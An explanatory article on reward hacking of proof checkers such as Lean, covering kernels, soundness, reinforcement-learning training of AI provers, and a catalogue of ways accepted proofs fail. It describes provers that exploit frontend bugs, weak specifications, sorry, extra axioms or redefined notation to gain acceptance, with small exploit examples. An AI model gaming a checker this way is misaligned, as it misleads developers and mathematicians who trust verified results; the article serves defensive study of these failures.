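# Reward hacking of proof checkers: when AI provers are rewarded for proofs that only pass

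## Proof checkers, soundness, and provers trained on acceptance

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and either accepts or rejects it. Most checkers are part of a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification on every input. AI developers also use them to train learned provers, which are AI models that write formal proofs, by rewarding the model whenever the checker accepts. Reward hacking in this setting means earning the reward with an invalid proof that the checker, or the software around it, accepts.

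*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines of Lean, which no referee is going to read. People can read the statement of the theorem, but they rely on the checker for the rest.

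### From a typed statement to a verdict

Take the claim that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, use it as their example of a Lean theorem. A user could type it, with a proof, like this:

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
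  intro P Q h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line gives a name and a statement. The other two are tactics, small programs that change the proof state, which consists of the available hypotheses and the goals left to prove. After `intro P Q h`, the proof state contains two propositions, P and Q, a hypothesis `h` that P ∧ Q holds, and the goal Q ∧ P. The `exact` line proves the goal by supplying the second half of `h` followed by the first.

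None of this text reaches the part of Lean that judges proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens first. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macro expansion replaces abbreviations with more basic syntax, and elaboration translates the result into a much simpler core language, running the tactics as it goes. These stages make up the frontend. For `swap` the frontend produces a proof term, the complete and explicit proof object:

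```lean
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a function that takes P, Q and a proof of P ∧ Q, and returns a proof of Q ∧ P. A function can be a proof because of an idea called propositions as types. Every expression in Lean has a type; the number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type. A term of type P ∧ Q is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q, and a term of type P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing a term of a given type, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type.

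The kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, does that check. It works out the type of the proof term, starting with the innermost parts. The function declares `h` to have type P ∧ Q, so `h.right` has type Q and `h.left` has type P. `And.intro` combines these proofs of Q and P into a proof of Q ∧ P. The whole function then has the type ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P. The kernel compares this type with the statement the user typed. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, calls this comparison "where the rubber meets the road". The comparison allows for definitional equality, under which two terms count as the same if they compute to the same thing, as 2 + 2 and 4 do. For `swap`, the two types match symbol for symbol, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had left the halves of the pair in their old order, the term would have proved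 P ∧ Q, and the kernel would have rejected it.

A bug in a tactic ordinarily results in a rejected proof, not a false theorem. Hubert and colleagues prove the same theorem with `simp`, an automatic simplifier that builds a longer and clumsier term, and the kernel checks that term in the same way. The frontend matters more for the statement than for the proof. When Nowak (2025) asked on Lean's public forum whether elaboration is trusted code, Henrik Böving replied that it is not in the usual sense, but that it could still mistranslate what the user meant to state. The kernel would then check a proof of a different theorem.

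### Axioms and sorry

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language manual, defines an axiom as a constant that the user postulates by giving it a name and a type, without constructing it. If the type is a statement, the constant counts as a proof of that statement. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, so the user is responsible for making sure it is. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns quotients, the types that result from treating related elements as equal.

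`sorry` is a placeholder for an unwritten proof, which lets someone sketch the main argument and fill in the lemmas later. The frontend records it as an axiom called `sorryAx`, which has a version for every type and so proves anything. The kernel's acceptance alone therefore does not show that a proof is finished. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the check marks Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem appear even when a lemma underneath still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing.

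### Why a small checker can be enough

Finding a proof requires choices that checking it does not. AlphaProof needed two to three days of problem-specific training for each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest prover solved 82.4% of the problems in miniF2F-test, a benchmark drawn largely from school competitions, with 32 attempts per problem, and 88.9% with 8,192. By the time the kernel checks a proof, every choice is already in the proof term, and the kernel only applies fixed rules to it. In Lean, elaboration fills in arguments that the user left out before the kernel checks the term.

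Proof assistants exploit this asymmetry through the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created the early proof checker Automath. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it outputs proofs in a form simple enough for a small, separately written program to check. The search for a proof can then be arbitrarily complicated and buggy, because trust in the result depends only on the small program. The Rocq manual describes the same division of labour, in which tactics build a term and a type checker verifies it. For Lean, *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that writing a checker is "not an afternoon project" but is within reach of an amateur. Lean's kernel was originally written in C++, and programmers have rewritten it in Rust and in Lean itself.

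Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes another tradition, in which proof assistants wrap the rules of logic in an abstract data type so that only the kernel's functions can create an object of type "theorem". These assistants need not produce a certificate for a second program to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel.

### Soundness, completeness, consistency

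A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs that are valid in its logic. It is complete if it accepts every valid proof. Consistency is a property of the logic itself and means that the logic contains no proof of False, the statement that is never true. (Logicians also call a logic complete if it proves or refutes every statement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic with mechanically checkable proofs and a modest amount of arithmetic can manage that.)

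Practical checkers give up some completeness, which does little harm. AlphaProof's version of Lean stops any tactic that runs past a time limit and caps the size of numbers, so it will reject some valid steps. The prover then loses a little reward and tries something else. Losing soundness is far worse, because a prover that finds a proof of False can use it to prove any statement.

False is an inductive type, a type that one defines by listing the ways to build its elements, and its list is empty. To define a function on an inductive type, one says what the function returns for each way of building an element. For False there is nothing to say, so a function from False to any type whatever comes for free. Two lines, adapted from an example in Lean's manual, show the consequence:

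```lean
axiom oops : False
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := oops.elim
```

The first line assumes a proof of False. The second applies that free function, `elim`, to it and gets 1 = 2. The same step would prove the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. In this example, `#print axioms one_eq_two` would list the assumed axiom by name. If the proof of False came instead from a soundness gap in the kernel, a flaw that lets through an invalid proof, there would be no axiom to list. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) records two Lean releases that fixed kernel soundness bugs found with the help of AI.

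Even if the kernel has no bugs, an accepted theorem can be false if the logic itself proves false statements. How much one must assume about the logic to rule this out depends on the form of the theorem. A Π₁ statement has the form "every natural number passes this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written this way. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that a Π₁ theorem must be true if the logic is consistent. If the theorem were false, some number would fail the test, and the logic could confirm the failure by calculation. It would then prove both the theorem and its negation. Statements of more complicated forms require the stronger assumption that the logic does not prove false statements of that kind.

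### Training on the verdict

Let s be a statement and p a candidate proof. Write A(s, p) = 1 if the checking software reports acceptance and A(s, p) = 0 otherwise. "Checking software" here includes the harness, the scripts that submit the proof, read the result and turn it into a score. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), for instance, uses a server that receives the text of a proof and returns a success status, any error messages and a flag for `sorry`. A typical training loop goes as follows:

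1. Pick a statement s from the training set.
2. Sample several candidate proofs p₁, …, pₖ from the model.
3. Run the checker on each and record the reward rᵢ = A(s, pᵢ).
4. Update the model so that proofs like the accepted ones become more probable, and repeat.

Expert iteration, one common form of the loop, discards failed proofs. Developers add the accepted proofs to a growing collection, fine-tune the model on it, and have the improved model attempt the remaining problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this work back to GPT-f, an OpenAI prover for the proof language Metamath. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) tried the method on artificial inequalities of graded difficulty and compared it with a control loop that sampled proofs without retraining. With retraining, the prover solved six problems at difficulty level 6,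 although nobody had supplied an example proof at that level. The loop can thus lead a model to techniques that no human demonstrated, and nothing in the loop restricts these to honest ones.

The other common form is reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures. Ren and colleagues use both forms in succession. For the second they choose an algorithm called GRPO, with 256 problems per iteration and 32 candidate proofs for each, 8,192 proofs in all. GRPO grades every proof against the others for the same problem. In its standard form the grade is

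(rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Suppose Lean accepts 4 of the 32 proofs. Each accepted proof then gets a grade of about +2.6 and each rejected one about −0.4, and the update makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all 32 fail or all 32 succeed, every rᵢ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem, so Ren and colleagues train only on problems that the model finds hard but can sometimes solve. If exactly one proof passes, it gets about +5.6. The formula gives accepted proofs higher grades when they are rarer, regardless of how they passed.

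Training methods differ in what they add to the checker's verdict. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also rewards individual tactics, using Lean's feedback on each step. AlphaProof subtracts 1 from the reward for every tactic, to encourage short proofs, and learns only from attempts that end in a verified proof or disproof. A trick that closed a hard goal in one step would therefore score higher than a genuine proof of fifty steps. As a safeguard, Hubert and colleagues run every finished proof through the standard Lean program again and confirm that it uses only the three usual axioms. They say this assurance assumes that the kernel is sound.

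### Accepted but not valid

What the developers want is validity. Write V(s, p) = 1 if p really is a proof of s in the logic, from the permitted axioms alone, and V(s, p) = 0 otherwise. A hack is a pair (s, p) with

A(s, p) = 1 and V(s, p) = 0.

Nobody can plug V into the training loop, since any program that tries to compute it is just another checker with its own possible flaws. The loop maximises the average of A, and the two averages differ by

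E[A] − E[V] = Pr(accepted but invalid) − Pr(valid but rejected).

A rising acceptance rate can mean that the model proves more theorems or that it has found more hacks, and the training curve looks the same in both cases. If the checker is sound and the harness is correct, they accept no invalid proofs, so training can raise the acceptance rate only through valid ones.

The definition includes the statement s because a prover usually submits a whole file, which could replace s with an easier theorem and prove that instead. The kernel would correctly accept the easier theorem, but a harness could wrongly credit the prover with proving s. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), on a prover from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a defence. A proof enters the training data only if Lean accepts it and a second program finds no tampering when it compares the syntax of the submitted file with that of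 the original statement. This check reduces the gap between A and V but does not eliminate it.

The definition does not require intent either. A model can find a hack by chance among thousands of samples, and the reward will make it more common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) predicts that provers will exploit any loophole that raises reward. Its main example does not support so strong a prediction, since it consists of at least three accepted proofs from one family of models, all of which exploited a single frontend bug that Lean's developers have since fixed.

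The definition excludes a related failure, the exploitation of weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs that provably meet a specification, and found that they had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the programs the tasks intended. The resulting proof can be valid, with A = V = 1, and still be worthless because the statement it proves is too weak.

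## The different ways an accepted proof can fail to show what it claims

A weak specification is only one of the reasons why an accepted proof may disappoint. Pollack (1997) set out the general problem with an example that was hypothetical at the time. Someone hands over some computer files that supposedly contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in a logic that the recipient already believes to be consistent. What else has to be right before the recipient should believe the theorem? Counting the logic itself, there are six places where things can go wrong:

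1. The logic is inconsistent. The checker applies the rules correctly, but the rules allow a proof of False.
2. The kernel's code has a bug. The program accepts a proof term that the logic rejects.
3. The compiler, the runtime or a number library has a bug. The kernel's source code is correct, but the computer does something other than what the source code describes.
4. The frontend or the harness reports success for something that the kernel never approved.
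5. Someone has redefined a name or a piece of notation. The kernel checks a valid proof, but the statement no longer means what it appears to mean.
6. The formal statement misrendered the intended claim from the start.

Only kernel bugs and bugs in the machinery that runs the kernel are soundness gaps. In an inconsistent logic the proof of False is valid, so a checker that accepts it is still sound. If the frontend or harness is at fault, the kernel may never have checked the proof. If the statement is wrong, the proof is a valid proof of something else. People who find any of these problems tend to announce that they have "broken Lean", but the remedies have little in common. Rechecking a proof with a second kernel can expose a kernel bug but not a badly translated statement, which calls for a careful reading of the statement itself.

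### Logic, kernel and machine

Inconsistent logics do occur. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types that was an element of itself, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. A flawless checker for that theory would accept Girard's proof, and so would every independent checker. For Lean this is a remote worry. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a checker for Lean that is itself a Lean program, cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. (These are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have worked with them for decades without meeting a contradiction.)

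That proof covers the rules on paper, but the kernel is a program that implements them. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. In July 2026, however, Lean 4's developers fixed a kernel bug that a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture had relied on. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts the developers' account. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a type check on certain inductive types. Lean's logic requires that check, so the fault was entirely in the code. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, since fixed, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof term could exploit both.

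Even a correct kernel can accept a false proof if the software it runs on has a bug. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, and nothing stopped it from overflowing. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a proof could trigger the overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The kernel would then keep using memory that the runtime had freed, and an attacker could exploit this to prove False. The same release stopped supporting old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for very large whole numbers, because they could return wrong results in rare cases.

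Nobody could have found either problem by reading the kernel's source code. A second kernel helps here only if it runs on different underlying software. The overflow did not affect nanoda, which is written in Rust and does not use Lean's runtime, whereas the checker lean4lean is a Lean program and does use it.

### Proofs that trust the compiler

Lean also lets users enlarge the trusted base on purpose. A calculation can settle many statements, such as that a particular large number is prime. The tactic `decide` proves such a statement by evaluating it according to the logical definitions. The kernel can repeat this evaluation, so the method is safe, but it is often slow. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom.

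A proof that uses `native_decide` depends on Lean's compiler and on every annotation that tells the compiler to replace a definition with faster code. Lean does not check that the replacement computes the same thing. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), a thread on Lean's forum, gives a small example in which a constant has the logical definition `true`, but an annotation makes the compiler run it as `false`. Ordinary evaluation proves that the constant equals `true` and `native_decide` proves that it equals `false`, which is a contradiction.

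Hanson planted that disagreement deliberately. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a security company's post from September 2026, describes a disagreement that was already in Lean. The company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts a slice of a string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Nobody had compared the two versions at such positions. With `native_decide`, the mismatch gives a proof that the empty string equals a non-empty one, and this leads to a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

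Lean's editor put blue check marks beside this proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom in addition to the three usual ones, with `native_decide` in its name. The kernel had verified that the theorem follows from those four axioms, which it does because the fourth is false and implies every statement. Trail of Bits is therefore right that this was not a kernel soundness bug.

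Uses of `native_decide` show up in a proof's axiom list, which makes them much easier to police than a runtime overflow, which leaves no trace there. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, each native computation has had its own axiom since version 4.29, so a reader can see exactly which results to take on trust. External checkers cannot confirm these results because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, does not allow the tactic, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends that harnesses forbid or carefully restrict it.

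### Success that the kernel never approved

Lean keeps the theorems it has accepted in a store called the environment, and later proofs can cite any of them. Normally the kernel checks a theorem before it is added, but a metaprogram can add one without this check, and Lean will still treat it as checked. The tool lean4checker catches this by running the stored declarations through the kernel again.

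A bug in Lean's `apply?`, which some of DeepSeek's proofs exploited, made Lean report success for theorems that never reached the kernel. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) points out that lean4checker would not have been enough in that case, since it does not check that any particular theorem is present. Mario Carneiro, the developer of lean4lean, noted in the same discussion that a file of stored proofs can be well formed and empty. Lean's axiom report has also had bugs. Thomas Zhu explained in the discussion that in Lean 4.19.0 the report could leave out axioms if an earlier error had occurred in the file, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

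It is a similar mistake for a harness to count a file with `sorry` or an extra axiom as a finished proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists both, along with weakening the theorem, among the ways an AI agent could game the checker. Its prover, EasyProver, has to work from a frozen theorem statement and uses comparator, Lean's official tool for judging untrusted proofs, which rejects `sorry` and any axiom outside a permitted list.

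One case from January 2026 falls between a failure of the kernel and a failure of the software around it. Hanson wrote a metaprogram that passed the kernel a "natural number" whose representation in memory was not that of any natural number. The kernel's fast arithmetic then confirmed two contradictory comparisons. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction, and the axiom report listed only a standard axiom. lean4checker accepted the result, as did SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submission with a reference file, until its maintainer patched it a few hours later. Comparator rejected it because it writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, for which the proof no longer worked.

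Hanson's case belongs with the frontend and harness failures rather than the kernel bugs, because the flaw was in how the term reached the kernel. SafeVerify's maintainer felt that a kernel with its own fast arithmetic ought to make that arithmetic robust. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, replied that the kernel assumes properly built terms and cannot guard every memory access against an attacker in the same process. The Lean Language Reference uses "soundness bug" fairly broadly, but its release notes distinguish bugs that need a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel from bugs that survive export to a file. Export is a good place to draw the line, because a bad proof that survives it exposes a flaw in how the kernel checks proof terms.

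### The same symbols with another meaning

In May 2025 Rute posted two lines of Lean that appear to prove `1 + 0 = 0`. Lean's frontend looks up what + means for each type, and a file can register a new meaning. Rute's first line registered multiplication as the addition of natural numbers, so the kernel received a proof that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true.

The project built without errors, lean4checker accepted it, and `#print axioms` showed no problem, yet Lean displayed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. Rute notes that this is not a soundness bug, and an independent kernel would not help, because the proof itself is valid. Rute also warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning could easily find such tricks.

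*Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, describes subtler disguises. An adversary could alter a definition so deep in the dependencies that no referee will look at it, or use Unicode characters that look like other characters. The chapter cites Freek Wiedijk's notion of Pollack consistency, which concerns whether a system can correctly read back the formulas it prints. Rute's theorem fails that test, because anyone who copied the printed line into a fresh file would get a different, false statement.

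Rute proposed an official tool that compares the submitted theorem with a reference version from a trusted source, and comparator now does this. It requires the two statements to match exactly, including every definition they use, and The Lean Language Reference confirms that this catches changes of notation. If the trusted statement is wrong, though, comparator will still require the submitted theorem to match it.

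### An audit of five benchmarks

A formal statement can have contradictory hypotheses, as in an early version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The formal version expressed minimality by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a period. Because the hypotheses contradict each other, a prover can derive anything from them, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

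In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman look for such errors in five benchmarks that developers use to test Lean provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several of these have competing versions, so the audit covers 13 variants with 10,318 problems in all.

Automatic checkers, metaprograms that go through each statement after elaboration, did most of the work. Many look for a particular hazard. Lean gives its functions a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined. For example, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. When a checker finds a division a/b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses with a few standard tactics, and reports a finding if they fail. Other checkers search for values that refute the theorem, or try to derive False from its hypotheses.

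The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that may be harmless, and 1,518 are possible divisions by zero. The checkers mechanically certified the fault in 398 findings (399 in one place in the text), for example with a counterexample.

Dividing 398 by 10,318 does not give a reliable error rate, because the variants overlap and one bad statement can count several times. The total also includes 199 axioms, all in ProverBench. An extra axiom is a defect, but it does not show that a problem misstates its source. The count can also miss errors, because the checkers cannot tell when a statement leaves out half of a problem. One miniF2F statement asks for a proof of an inequality but omits the original's request to determine when equality holds.

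Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman tested language models on these semantic errors, using 92 problems whose faults were already known. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, caught 87% of the errors when it reasoned at length, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Experts can misjudge fidelity too. The audit criticises a ProofNet exercise on linear maps for dropping the textbook's assumption that the space is finite-dimensional, which it wrongly calls necessary. With the axiom of choice, which Lean has, the theorem holds in every dimension, so a proof of the formal version would prove more than the exercise asks.

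Faulty statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. The three authors corrected by hand 20 problems that certified faults had made unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 0 solved to 3, and Kimina-Prover-8B from 0 to 2. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the effect on a whole benchmark, but the results show that impossible problems had hidden some of the provers' ability. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. The provers in the audit had lower pass rates on the repaired statements in ProofNet#, a hand-corrected version of ProofNet, than on the weaker originals.

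The same thing happens outside benchmarks. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 from the list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Claims wider than the theorem

Sometimes the formal statement is fine, but people claim more than it proves. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author used Claude to attack the program. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified.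 Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it altered inputs, for about 19 hours.

In more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code. They did find a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. That part read a size from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's real size. The compression routines were verified, but a reader could easily have taken "verified" to describe the whole program.

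The fuzzers also found a bug in Lean's runtime. The function that reserves memory for arrays added a few bytes to the requested size without checking that the sum still fitted in 64 bits. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped round to about 23 bytes, and the program then wrote past the end of that block. A fix was pending when the post appeared. The post is right that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime, but it demonstrates only a memory fault in a running program, not the kernel accepting a false theorem.

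Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, dispute another broad claim, that a Lean proof verifies the paper it accompanies. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper with an accompanying Lean proof, but the two do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean lemma is weaker because it needs m + 5. The two proofs sum different series, and the one in Lean uses an extra derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

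Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, along with a wrong proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, an AI will work around a mistake in the written proof and leave it uncorrected in the text.

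Almost none of this concerns checkers. Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct. In both examples the prover found a valid proof of the right theorem, which is what its developers want it to do. The proof supports the claim that solutions can blow up, but it would be wrong to claim that Lean has checked the printed lemma with m + 4 derivatives, because the formal lemma misstates it.

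They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A textbook might pick a polynomial p, define n as the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(n + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is school algebra if such an n exists, but otherwise r does not exist and a faithful translator should refuse. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions, implies that no program can always tell the two cases apart, even if it could solve the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Lean accepts the obvious translation in both cases, because its function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty.

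This result limits translators but not checkers, because the statement a checker receives already gives r a value. Even for translators, it rules out only a program that handles every possible text without help, and human referees have no general method either. In practice, a translator could add the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis, where a reader would see it, though this would depart from the author's wording.

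Their example from practice is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, as a library of 45,000 verified declarations. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy examined only one of the books, for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had a formal version. Lean had accepted all of these formal statements, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error.

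### Which check catches which failure

In the table, "build" means that the project compiles without errors and the editor shows its check marks. Compiler and runtime failures have two rows because `native_decide` leaves a trace in the axiom list and other bugs of this kind do not.

| What goes wrong | Example | What catches it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent logic | A type of all types that is an element of itself | A mathematical study of the logic; `#print axioms`, if the cause is an added axiom | Every checker for that logic |
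| Bug in the kernel's code | The type check missing before Lean 4.32.2 | An independent checker without the same bug | Build; `#print axioms`; lean4checker; comparator with Lean's own kernel alone |
| Bug in the runtime or number library | The reference count that overflowed before Lean 4.33.1 | An independent checker that does not use the faulty component, such as nanoda | Build; `#print axioms`; lean4checker |
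| Bug in the compiler or compiled code, reached through `native_decide` | The string slice behind the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | `#print axioms`; comparator | Build |
| Success that the kernel never approved | A metaprogram that stores a theorem without sending it to the kernel | lean4checker; comparator | Build; `#print axioms` |
| Redefined names or notation | Multiplication registered as addition, so that `1 + 0 = 0` | comparator, with a trusted statement to compare against | Build; `#print axioms`; lean4checker; independent checkers used alone |
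| Misrendered statement | The minimal period that ruled out zero | A careful human reader; a search for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses | Every proof checker, including comparator |

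## Comparing terms without checking their types

Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 because the kernel lacked one type check, on a part of a definition that seemed to do nothing. One missing check can lead to a proof of False because a kernel checks the types in a term once, when the term comes in. After that, most of its comparisons rely on those types being correct without rechecking them.

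### Reduce, compare heads, recurse

Suppose `Vec Nat n` is the type of lists of exactly n natural numbers, and a function that expects a `Vec Nat 5` receives a `Vec Nat (2 + 3)`. The two types are different expressions, but they compute to the same thing, and nobody wants to prove that 2 + 3 = 5 before calling the function. Definitional equality spares users that work. Whenever a term has one type and its surroundings require another, the kernel tests whether the two types are definitionally equal, roughly as follows:

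1. If the two terms are identical, the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, reduce each term (that is, compute with it) until its outermost part, the head, is fixed.
3. If the heads differ, the answer is no, apart from a few special rules.
4. If the heads agree, compare the remaining parts pairwise by the same procedure.

In the example, both heads are `Vec` and both first arguments are `Nat`. The second arguments, 2 + 3 and 5, are written differently, but 2 + 3 reduces to 5, so the two terms are equal.

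*Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the kinds of reduction. A function applied to an argument, `(fun x => b) a`, becomes `b` with `a` in place of `x`. A defined name becomes its definition. Reading a field from a record gives the field's contents, and a pattern match becomes the branch for the constructor that built the matched value.

The order of these steps hardly affects the answer, but it greatly affects the running time. Lean's kernels unfold definitions lazily. Each definition has a height, which reflects how many layers of other definitions lie beneath it. If one term starts with a definition of height 12 and the other with one of height 10, the kernel unfolds the first, since it may turn into something like the second. If both start with the same definition, the kernel compares the arguments before it unfolds anything. If the arguments differ, it still has to unfold the definition, because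 a function that ignores its argument gives equal results for different inputs.

To compare `fun x : A => b` with `fun y : B => c`, the kernel first compares A with B. It then replaces both x and y with the same fresh variable and compares the bodies. Where that variable appears at the same place in both bodies, the kernel accepts the two occurrences as equal without checking their type again. This is safe because the kernel has already found A and B to be equal.

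### When the answer depends on the type

Lean's type `Unit` has exactly one element, so Lean treats any two variables x and y of type `Unit` as equal. The procedure above would find them unequal, because neither reduces to anything and their names differ. That result would be correct if x and y had type `Bool`, since one could be true and the other false. The terms look the same in both cases, and only their types differ.

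A typed comparison carries the type along. It asks whether t and u are equal as elements of A, which type theorists write as

Γ ⊢ t ≡ u : A,

where Γ lists the variables in play and their types. If A is `Unit`, the answer is yes at once. If A is a function type, the comparison applies t and u to a fresh variable and compares the results at the result type. An untyped comparison receives only t and u. It is simpler and faster, since it need not work out a type for every pair of subterms.

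Lean's kernel mixes the two methods. Its comparison function takes two expressions and no type, and infers a type only when a special rule needs it. One such rule covers types like `Unit`. Another, proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same statement equal. This is convenient for records that contain a number and a proof about it, because two such records count as equal whenever their numbers do.

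The mixture misses some equalities. Let f and g be variables of type `Nat → Unit`. For every n, f n and g n are equal, so a typed comparison would find f and g equal. The tests in *Type Checking in Lean 4* equate f with `fun n => f n`, and `fun n => f n` with g. But no test applies when f and g are compared directly, because neither is written with `fun` and their type is a function type, not a one-element type. A kernel that follows these tests therefore treats f and g as unequal and may reject a valid proof.

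Wrongly accepting two terms as equal would be a serious error. For example, a checker might accept two terms as equal whenever the first has type `Unit`, without checking the second term's type. This shortcut is correct as long as the checker only compares terms of the same type. But if it compares the element of `Unit` with true and then with false, it will accept both equalities, which makes true equal to false. Lean's rule avoids this by also comparing the two types.

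### What the shortcuts assume

*Lean4Lean* describes where Lean's kernel assumes that a term is well typed. The function that infers a term's type checks every part of the term unless its `inferOnly` mode is on. In that mode, it skips the checks and works out the type that the term has if it is well typed. Similarly, reduction gives a result equal to the original term provided that the original was well typed.

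Checking a term once and then relying on the result is sensible only if the term stays well typed while the kernel works on it. Two theorems would guarantee that. The first is that reduction preserves types: if e has type A and e reduces to e′, then e′ has type A. The second is that equal function types have equal parts. In symbols, for functions whose result type does not depend on the argument,

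if (A → B) ≡ (A′ → B′), then A ≡ A′ and B ≡ B′.

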